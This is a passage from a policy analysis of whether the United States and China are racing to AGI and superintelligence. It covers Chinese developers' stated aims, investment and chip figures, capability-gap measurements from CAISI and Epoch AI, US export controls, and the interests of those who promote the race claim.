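Qian finds that researchers in the two countries mean different things by self-improvement. Those in the leading American laboratories usually expect AI to automate coding, then AI research, with gains that compound within a few years or even months. Chinese researchers more often think human-level intelligence will require contact with the physical world. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes building a brain that understands language and images, then giving it hands and feet. The system predicts what will happen, acts, observes the result and adjusts itself. This loop is far slower than one that runs only in software, because robots break and factories take time to build.

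Scientists with no shares to sell hold similar views. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began work on AI in robots in the 1980s, expects AI to learn first from people, then from virtual worlds and finally from the physical world. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* found developers there who also expect AGI to emerge from real-world inputs in a self-improving cycle.

Each country's circumstances favour its own theory. China has many factories and robots but too few of the advanced chips that American companies have, so its researchers have an incentive to believe in a route where chips matter less. Qian thinks genuine conviction, state policy and scarcity have developed together in China, and that scientists' ideas are now reaching the government. The new five-year plan encourages researchers to "explore pathways" towards AGI and mentions it separately from general-purpose models, which makes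 it harder to read the Chinese term as "general-purpose AI". Qian still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

The comparison fits some companies badly. Liang dismisses world models as "irrelevant" to higher intelligence, according to ChinaTalk. He expects DeepSeek to end up in robotics, but only after self-improving AI has worked out how, which is close to the American theory. Qian also gives examples of Chinese developers who follow the American route without using its vocabulary. MiniMax, which its peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement. Tencent has now used the phrase, so the difference between the two countries is smaller than their scientists' speeches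 suggest.

Some Chinese developers talk about superintelligence too, though most of the companies use only the term AGI. Wu explicitly treats AGI as a step towards superintelligence, and by April 2025 Tang was already describing research on "superintelligence and superalignment" (superalignment means methods for keeping a superintelligence under human control). The two goals are also harder to separate once a company wants AI that builds better AI. Liang talks about robots that meet ordinary people's needs for food, clothing and travel, but he never says that he would stop at human level, and his plan gives him no reason to.

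### What changed after April 2025

In April 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic on whether China was racing to AGI. The believer could quote Liang, Tang and Yang. The sceptic replied that Baidu's Robin Li thought AGI was far off, and that investors were not backing the AGI enthusiasts. Apart from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, no major Chinese start-up was valued above $3.3 billion, while OpenAI was valued at $300 billion. The sceptic thought China lacked belief in AGI more than it lacked chips. ChinaTalk sided with the sceptic, especially on government policy, but said it might reconsider if the government or major investors began to concentrate resources radically and changed their tone.

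The tone has changed. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next, where the speakers included Tang, Yang and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Some funding has also grown. Estimates cited in the 2025 debate valued DeepSeek at $1 billion to $10 billion; a year later investors accepted a valuation of about $54 billion in a funding round that included 10 billion yuan from Tencent. Yicai's *Tencent Chooses to Be an AI Company* (2026) reports that Tencent has invested in almost all of China's leading model developers. Tencent's capital payments reached 65.1 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier, and its managers expect them to stay near that level through 2027.

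China's resources remain scattered, however. The state's AI fund supplied only 1 billion yuan of DeepSeek's 50 billion. Liang complained to investors that China has far too many companies building the same kind of model, while America has "maybe three". The sceptic was right that there was no national push, and there still isn't one, but the argument that Chinese companies and investors do not take AGI seriously is less convincing now.

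### Belief in AGI or a search for revenue

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that he thinks Chinese firms are more committed to AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believe, and called himself "an outlier" for thinking so. He cited DeepSeek's stated goal, Moonshot's aims of "AGI and globalization", and other companies' talk of self-improvement on earnings calls.

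Others think adoption and revenue explain more. Qian reports that many Chinese AI governance researchers still regard DeepSeek, and perhaps Zhipu, as the only companies pursuing AGI. Her *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* opens with an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai, whose customers joke that it is all about bubbles, to warn that the term is often just a business buzzword. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, describes an industry focused on survival. ByteDance cut the price of its main model by 99 per cent in May 2024, its rivals followed within days, and companies poach each other's researchers.

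Tencent's executives sounded much like this in August. In the *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), they justify their spending by the profits they expect from office software, coding tools and an assistant inside the WeChat app. They add that if all else failed, Tencent could rent out the computers and recover its costs. But they were talking to shareholders, who were already asking when the spending would pay off and would not have been reassured by plans for superintelligence. Tencent told developers about its self-improvement loop seventeen days later.

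Both accounts of Tencent can be true. Qian points out that automated coding and research are useful to a company whatever it believes about AGI, so Chorzempa and the sceptics may disagree about motives but expect much the same behaviour. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* similarly argues that a government can want both wide use of AI, which brings in money and political support, and frontier research, which brings self-reliance. Chinese developers may also understate their ambitions. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that justify AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus because officials want to hear about that programme.

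A company's behaviour affects the risk of losing control of AI more than its motives do, because an AI that improves itself is no safer if it began as an office assistant. But the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence depends on why Chinese developers are in a hurry.

### Whom they say they are racing

The Wire China's September 2025 article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argues that the race to AGI is among American companies. There is good evidence that American companies are racing one another. The leading developers share a goal and compete for the same few researchers; when Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, it recruited heavily from the others. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, told Thompson that many of the people building AI at these companies grew up on science fiction about life after AGI and believe they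 are building that future. They would presumably still want to build it if China had no AI industry. Yet the companies do mention China, particularly when they discuss policy. OpenAI has claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Amodei has hoped for a world in which America alone leads.

The Chinese half of the argument was already weakening when it appeared, since Wu gave his speech the same month. Chinese companies do want AGI, but their leaders mostly talk about markets when they explain the hurry. Wu named no American rival in Hangzhou. He said that demand had exceeded expectations and that the world might have room for only five or six giant AI clouds, so Alibaba had to become one of them. Tencent's managers told staff in November 2026 that AI was a matter of "life and death", meaning that it could overturn Tencent's existing businesses. America came up on that month's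 earnings call as an obstacle. According to the blogger Wei Xi (2026), in *Xiaowei Has 30 Million Daily Users*, Tencent's president said a new American limit on the computing power that overseas data centres may supply to Chinese companies would delay its next model.

Liang constantly compares DeepSeek with American companies. He expects Chinese models to win on cost and perhaps on product quality, and three or four Chinese developers to survive a price war. ChinaTalk wrote that he "doesn't sound like he is racing against time". Some statements do express national feeling. Tang has spoken of an "aim to lead the world", and Liang used the phrase "historic mission" about ending China's dependence on foreign chips. Founders who depend on the Party's goodwill have reason to use such phrases. They also have reason to avoid announcing a race for world domination, so their silence about it is weak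 evidence that nobody wants it.

Chorzempa takes Chinese laboratories' ambitions more seriously than most, but says they see themselves as "fast followers". They let American companies deal with the hard problems of alignment and security, and expect to build on the results. That strategy could fail badly if the Americans have not solved those problems by the time Chinese models catch up. It also means that American companies partly set the pace for Chinese ones, which would have less to copy if the Americans slowed down.

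## Measurements: money, chips and the capability gap

If Chinese developers are fast followers, measurements should show how far behind they are and whether China is trying hard to take the lead. Spending, chips and test scores are harder to exaggerate than claims made in speeches. They still need interpreting, because a country can build many data centres without wanting superintelligence.

### What a race would look like

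A government that believed the race claim would probably concentrate money and chips on a few developers and accept heavy losses. It would buy every advanced chip it could get, sell none to its rival and hide its progress. Rendall and colleagues note that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared in AI. A government that wanted AI mainly for economic growth would spread its money across many companies, favour cheap models, and protect its own chipmakers even while their chips were worse than foreign ones.

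Companies' aims are harder to infer from their spending. A company that expects superintelligence and one that expects to sell a lot of office software will both build data centres, so the total spent is weaker evidence than who pays and how they divide the money.

### Money

The United States spends far more on AI than China does. Stanford University's latest AI Index puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The previous edition, covering 2024, gave $109.1 billion for the United States and $9.3 billion for China. These figures leave out government money, which matters more in China.

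Capital spending, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them, is a better guide to who can train the largest models. Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined total of roughly $650 billion that year. Amazon accounted for about $200 billion, some of it for warehouses. Bank of America forecast that China's AI capital spending would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan (at most $98 billion) in 2025, with up to 400 billion yuan coming from the government. Tencent spent 65.1 billion yuan (a little over $9 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, less than a fifth of Amazon's planned quarterly average.

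American investors have put enough money into frontier AI to affect their whole economy. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, the US economy would have grown by only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025 without data centres and the software and equipment that go with them. In China, companies compete for subsidies that come mostly from local governments and usually go to whole industries, which is a poor way to build one superintelligence quickly.

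Chinese investors have become bolder, though. Zhipu (Z.ai) had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and by July 2026 the stock market valued it at about $65 billion, more than 600 times as much. Both figures come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which its parent agency, NIST, now calls CAISSI). Investors who pay that price expect more than factory software, but they are private investors hoping for a return, so their optimism is not evidence of a state programme.

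So the American pattern looks more like a race to the frontier than the Chinese one does. But the money is private, and the companies spending it are also racing each other.

### Chips and data centres

The gap is widest in chips. American companies design the best AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which come from a single Dutch supplier. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2025 output had about 5 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and that the share would fall to about 2 per cent by 2027 because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Both men were defending export controls,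 which Kessler administers and McGuire wants to keep strict. But even if the true share were four times McGuire's estimate, Huawei would still be far behind.

Estimates of each country's share of the world's compute are rougher. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of the computing power in their sample was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. The sample covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total in early 2025, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose their machines. These figures also leave out the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent American chips.

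China does better on buildings and electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that the United States accounted for 45 per cent of the electricity used by data centres worldwide in 2024 and China for 25 per cent, including data centres not used for AI. According to CSIS, China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so power is less likely to hold it back. But in March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese reports that up to 80 per cent of the country's new computing capacity was idle, after local governments and inexperienced investors had rushed to build it. A country in a hurry to reach superintelligence would have used those chips, so the waste looks like the result of an ordinary investment boom.

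### How to calculate a lag

People usually measure the capability gap between American and Chinese models in months. The simplest method is to score every model on one scale, choose an American model, find the first Chinese model to match its score, and count the months between the two release dates.

The first step is the hardest, because models take many different tests. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model *i* has an ability θᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

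p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. The odds of success are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro that April, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

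For example, CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, a lag of 187 days, or about six months. On CAISI's hacking tests alone, GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model from February 2026, a lag of four months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates the gap for every day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese score on that day and counts back to the last day when the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap grows by a day every day until a new Chinese model reduces it. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, released in March 2023. Just after a Chinese model catches up, Epoch's method gives a smaller gap than subtracting release dates would,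 because it counts from the day the American leader moved past that score rather than the day it first reached it.

All these figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. Its uncertainty range for DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the best Chinese models of December 2025, runs from 141.0 to 147.2, a width equal to more than five months' progress at that rate. So a fall in the gap from seven months to five could easily be noise.

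### Where the gap stood in 2026

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 run from a few weeks to nine months. Much of the argument concerned Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released on 16 July. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the lead. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported the day after the release that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

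A week later, British and American government testers gave a less favorable assessment. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a second test, on 41 security flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. These were small, preliminary tests of one skill, and Kimi K3 still beat every earlier open-weight model.

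In its own study of hacking ability, UK AISI found that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones. This matters for the race claim because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models since January 2026 can therefore serve as a rough comparison of the two countries.

| Source | Comparison | Result |
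|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months, by subtraction |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models of early to mid-2025 |
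| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Third place overall |

The excitement of July did not last. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, and blamed export controls, China's immature chips and an American crackdown on copying. Most of the systematic measurements are consistent with a lag of four to eight months.

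A lag of the same number of months may also mean a larger gap in ability than it used to, because the best closed models have apparently been improving faster. Epoch's four-month gap between open and closed models corresponds to eight points on its index, which would have taken almost seven months to gain at the earlier rate of progress. A Chinese developer can therefore be fewer months behind without being any closer in ability.

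### What distorts the figures

The estimated gap depends most on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent, but on CAISI's hacking challenges they scored 32 and 71 per cent. A developer can choose tests on which its model does well, or train the model on published questions, which makes the scores a poor measure of its ability. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some private, so developers could not prepare for those.

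CAISI is not neutral either. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls and has an interest in showing that they work. But its finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world at its release did not help the case that the controls work, and its hacking results agree well with the British ones.

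Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which is a worse measure. The Stanford index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart in April 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) quotes Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 per cent, "the lowest on record". These figures probably come from different scales, since the gap did not triple between April and May. On any test, the percentage also shrinks as both models approach full marks.

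Unreleased models distort the estimates in China's favour. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so counting from the release date shortens the American lead by four months. In a forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one commenter compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, with an Anthropic model from February. Another replied that Anthropic already had its much stronger Mythos model in February, so the true gap was about six months. Unreleased models matter most to the race claim because an intelligence explosion would begin inside a laboratory, with models that outsiders could not test. Chinese developers may hold models back too, but they have fewer spare chips for training them.

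The third distortion is copying. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Many do this with their own models, but American companies object when rivals do it with theirs. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in January 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than its other scores would imply. That would make sense if American models refuse most requests for help with hacking, since a copier would then have few such answers to learn from.

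If Chinese models improve partly by learning from American ones, a six-month lag shows how quickly they can follow, but not how fast they would improve alone or whether they could lead. Copying is unlikely to explain all of their progress. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which makes it by far the largest open-weight model. Moonshot needed a lot of chips and engineering skill to train it, even if it also used answers from American models.

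### DeepSeek's R1

All these problems were present in January 2025, when one Chinese release quickly changed American opinion. DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that reasoned step by step before answering, as OpenAI's best models did, on January 20. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

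DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of the earlier model on which it built R1 cost less than $6 million. The estimate left out research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips, but many people concluded that a small Chinese company had matched America's best for that sum. R1 also fell slightly short of the best American models, scoring 139 on Epoch's index against nearly 143 for OpenAI's o1, released the month before. OpenAI had already announced o3, which scored about 147, and no Chinese model had overtaken o3 by the end of 2025.

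R1 showed that Chinese engineers could reproduce a new American technique within months and with weaker chips, which many in Washington had doubted. But American perceptions of the gap changed much more than the gap itself, and they changed in the same way when Kimi K3 came out eighteen months later.

### American chip policy as evidence

R1 also intensified the debate over export controls, which are the best evidence of whether Washington acts as if it is in a race. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The controls followed in October and barred chips above certain limits on processing power and on the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia designed slower chips for China within those limits, and DeepSeek trained on some of them. The government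 banned those chips too, a year after the first controls. This looks like the conduct of a country determined to stay ahead.

The Trump administration has been less consistent. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the second round of controls. In July it reversed that decision, and in August it agreed to take 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25 per cent. The same day, federal prosecutors said they had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, including H200s, to China and elsewhere. By November 2026 the administration was tightening controls again, with the limit on overseas data centres that Tencent complained about.

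Rendall and colleagues read the repeated loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. A government that thought superintelligence would decide everything would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build it in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

The administration's defenders reply that the sales were a way to compete. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. On this view, if Chinese developers can buy good American chips, they will write software for those chips and buy less from Huawei, which will then have less money to improve its own. Washington still banned sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China, which the defenders expect to keep America ahead. The Chinese government seems to have believed part of this argument, since it limited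 imports of the H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers.

The reply makes more sense for a long industrial contest than for a race to superintelligence, because dependence takes years to build, while a chip can be used to train a model immediately. An official who expected superintelligence by 2028 would worry far more about how many chips Chinese laboratories had in 2026 than about Huawei's market share in 2035. Trade talks with Beijing, the revenue and Nvidia's lobbying may also have mattered. Rendall and colleagues are right that a single-minded racer would not have acted this way, though the behaviour was compatible with a wish to dominate the world AI market.

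Smuggling weakens the controls and makes every estimate of Chinese compute less certain. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is not far below the maximum that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. Smuggling shows that Chinese companies badly want American chips, as Liang's remark to investors about "noncompliant" ones also suggests. It doesn't show that they want the chips to build superintelligence, because a company would smuggle them just as readily to run a popular chatbot.

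### Could China overtake, and is it trying to?

A lag of four to eight months is short enough that China could overtake the United States. This could happen if American progress stalled, if a Chinese laboratory found a better method first, or if American companies stopped for a year while Chinese ones carried on. China's shortage of chips makes overtaking harder. The shortage would matter most in an intelligence explosion, when developers would need computing power to run huge numbers of AI researchers as well as to train new models.

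The lag is much weaker evidence about whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Companies that only wanted to sell cheap coding assistants would follow the American leaders just as closely, because customers compare products. How Chinese companies release their models is better evidence. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have published the parameters of their best models, so American laboratories can download and study them within days. Open release wins users abroad and makes up for a small marketing budget, but it is a strange way to pursue a technology that is supposed to give its sole owner power over everyone else. A company could stop publishing once its models became good enough, and Alibaba already kept its largest model of 2025 closed. If the others did the same while Beijing gathered the country's scattered chips into one or two laboratories, that would be much stronger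 evidence of a race than the lag shrinking by another month.

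## Who makes the race claim and what they gain

Most people who say that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence are American, and many run AI companies, invest in them or sell to the government. They have used the claim to ask for lighter rules, public contracts, more electricity and permission to use copyrighted text. People who deny that there is a race have interests too. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, the Chinese government wants the United States to lift its export controls, and campaigners for a slowdown need an answer to the objection that China would carry on. These interests affect how far a listener should trust each speaker, though they don't settle whether the claim is true.

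### Studies of the speakers

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, circulated *The Most Dangerous Fiction* in May 2025 and published it as a book chapter in 2026. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* compares what Western advocates of racing say about China with how Chinese officials and developers describe their own aims. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He adds that many of its most prominent promoters gain from it directly through investment, looser rules and influence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the superintelligence version of the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

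Ó hÉigeartaigh finds part of the reasoning behind the race claim plausible, namely that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he argues that China is not racing. That was easier to argue in May 2025, before Alibaba's Eddie Wu described a route to superintelligence, but the claim that the two countries are racing to it still comes mostly from Americans.

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how people have used the race claim. In an article based on the paper, Liu uses congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements, company submissions, contracts and appointments to compare what people said about China with what they wanted at the time. The threat they described stayed much the same for nine years, but the remedies they proposed changed and sometimes contradicted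 one another. Officials under President Biden cited the race as a reason to keep American chips out of China, while some of President Trump's advisers cite it as a reason to sell them there.

This history shows that the claim was useful to many people, but it is weaker evidence of how much difference the claim made, because companies with no Chinese rivals also ask for lighter rules. Advocates may cite China simply because that argument works best. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

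The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, says that from the mid-2010s companies used the idea of a race mainly to resist new rules, including a federal data protection law. In 2025 it described an "AI arms race 2.0", in which companies also sought investment, subsidies and export policies that suited them. It argues that a company that presents itself as a national asset may become too strategically important for the government to let it fail. Companies that had avoided working with the armed forces also became more open to it. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses in January 2024, Meta offered its Llama models for national security work that November, and Google dropped its ban on weapons in February 2025.

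The fourth study, Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), has the most clearly defined body of evidence, six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. Three recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies serve the nation by building it. Leach calls the last "AI nationalism". Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, for instance, urged senators to weigh security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and wanted AI that strengthens democracy.

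Leach concludes that senators adopted the industry's way of thinking. The method cannot establish that, since senators worried about China long before these witnesses arrived, and Leach gives representative quotations without counting how often each theme came up. Leach also says that industry supplied ten of sixteen witnesses, but the study elsewhere gives a total of 21, which would make ten slightly under half. Some of the "AI nationalism" has little to do with a race. For example, Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia AI, warned senators not to copy China's regulations. None of the passages Leach quotes mentions a Chinese attempt to build superintelligence. They show executives and senators agreeing on the much weaker claim that America should lead in AI.

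### The commission's Manhattan Project

The race claim got its most official endorsement from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress. On 19 November 2024 it published 32 recommendations. The first, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress should set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission also wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority over other buyers. It offered no specific plan for funding these measures, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*.

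The report contained no evidence of a comparable Chinese programme. Its 793 pages and 344 endnotes mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that America race to build it. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who went through the report on the day it came out, found summaries of China's wish to lead in AI and to withstand American controls, but nothing about a Chinese AGI project. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's statement that the two countries were "neck and neck", but that statement was about emerging technologies in general. The expert testimony was not obviously about AGI either. At a hearing on technology that February, two analysts from the research organisation RAND spoke about AI in Chinese influence operations and about quantum technology.

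Even so, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Reuters printed the statement unchallenged in a story of about 300 words, which far more people will have read than the report. Helberg had not replied to Lovely's request for comment when the critique appeared.

Lovely also listed elementary mistakes by the commission. It referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model". In one sentence, it defined AGI both as AI that is at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. One reader objected that people can grasp the importance of AGI without knowing product names, and that the 2017 Chinese plan Lovely quoted doesn't show what policy Beijing might have adopted privately since. The second objection is sound, though Lovely had not claimed to know that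 China wasn't racing. Lovely replied that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself informative. That seems right, because a panel that wanted Congress to fund a race had good reason to publish any evidence it had. Secret evidence may exist, but the report gave readers no grounds to repeat Helberg's statement as fact. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in the 1950s that turned out not to exist.

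Helberg had connections to people who would gain from the proposal. He was a senior adviser to Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the Pentagon. He had co-founded the Hill and Valley Forum, which has brought technology investors and members of Congress together since March 2023 to counter Chinese influence. When the report came out, he also suggested simpler rules for data centres. Three weeks later Trump chose him for a senior post at the State Department.

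A year later, Congress had not set up the programme. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI. The recommendation mainly affected the debate. Supporters and critics of racing have cited it ever since, and its official origin makes the race claim look better researched than it was.

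### Requests attached to the claim

OpenAI was making this argument years before the commission. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The Chinese plan published that July does not describe such a project.

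In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan. Transformer found that the document names China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, relief from state laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted work. It wrote that if American companies did not get what they needed, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI" (quoted in The Wire China). Google's submission, sent the same day, was calmer and described a "global AI competition" in which policy decisions would determine the outcome.

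Transformer's account supplies most of the other cases:

| Speaker | What they said about China | What they wanted or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, a data company | Full-page advertisement, January 2025: "America Must Win the AI War" | A $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 |
| Palantir | Either America owns AI or China and Russia do | Contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | A Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
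| American Edge Project, funded by Meta | State laws would let China "surge ahead" | Fewer state laws |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | "The free world's very survival is at stake" | A hedge fund managing over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres |

These entries show who gained, but not that they gained because of what they said. Armies buy data software whether or not anyone is building superintelligence, and the $10 billion for Palantir is the most it could receive. Scale AI won its contract more than two years before it ran its advertisement, though its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, had also pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

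Some of the arguments fail a fact-check. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. But in 2024 private investors put almost twelve times as much into American AI as into Chinese AI, so his figure could be true only of some kinds of government spending, if at all.

The companies have also put money into politics. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Altman and Karp each gave the same amount personally. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Transformer reported that the fund claimed an early victory after decisive wins in Texas and North Carolina in 2026. A group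 called Public First Action finances a rival network of funds, which backs candidates who want more regulation. Anthropic gave that group $20 million, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warns about China. Companies that believe in a contest with China therefore don't all take the same view of regulation.

Even if the race claim were true, most of these requests would need a further argument. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) identifies three premises behind the demand for lighter rules: that a lead gained through speed would last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed protects the country better than the rules would. Abiri rejects all three, though the evidence against the first is weak because it relies on the shrinking percentage gap between American and Chinese models' test scores, which is a poor measure. The premises are still the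 right ones to examine, and they fit some requests better than others. A shortage of electricity could delay a new model by months, while a duty to tell the government about safety tests would hardly delay it at all. Yet Trump ended such a duty in one of his first acts in office, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real*.

### Interests in denying the race

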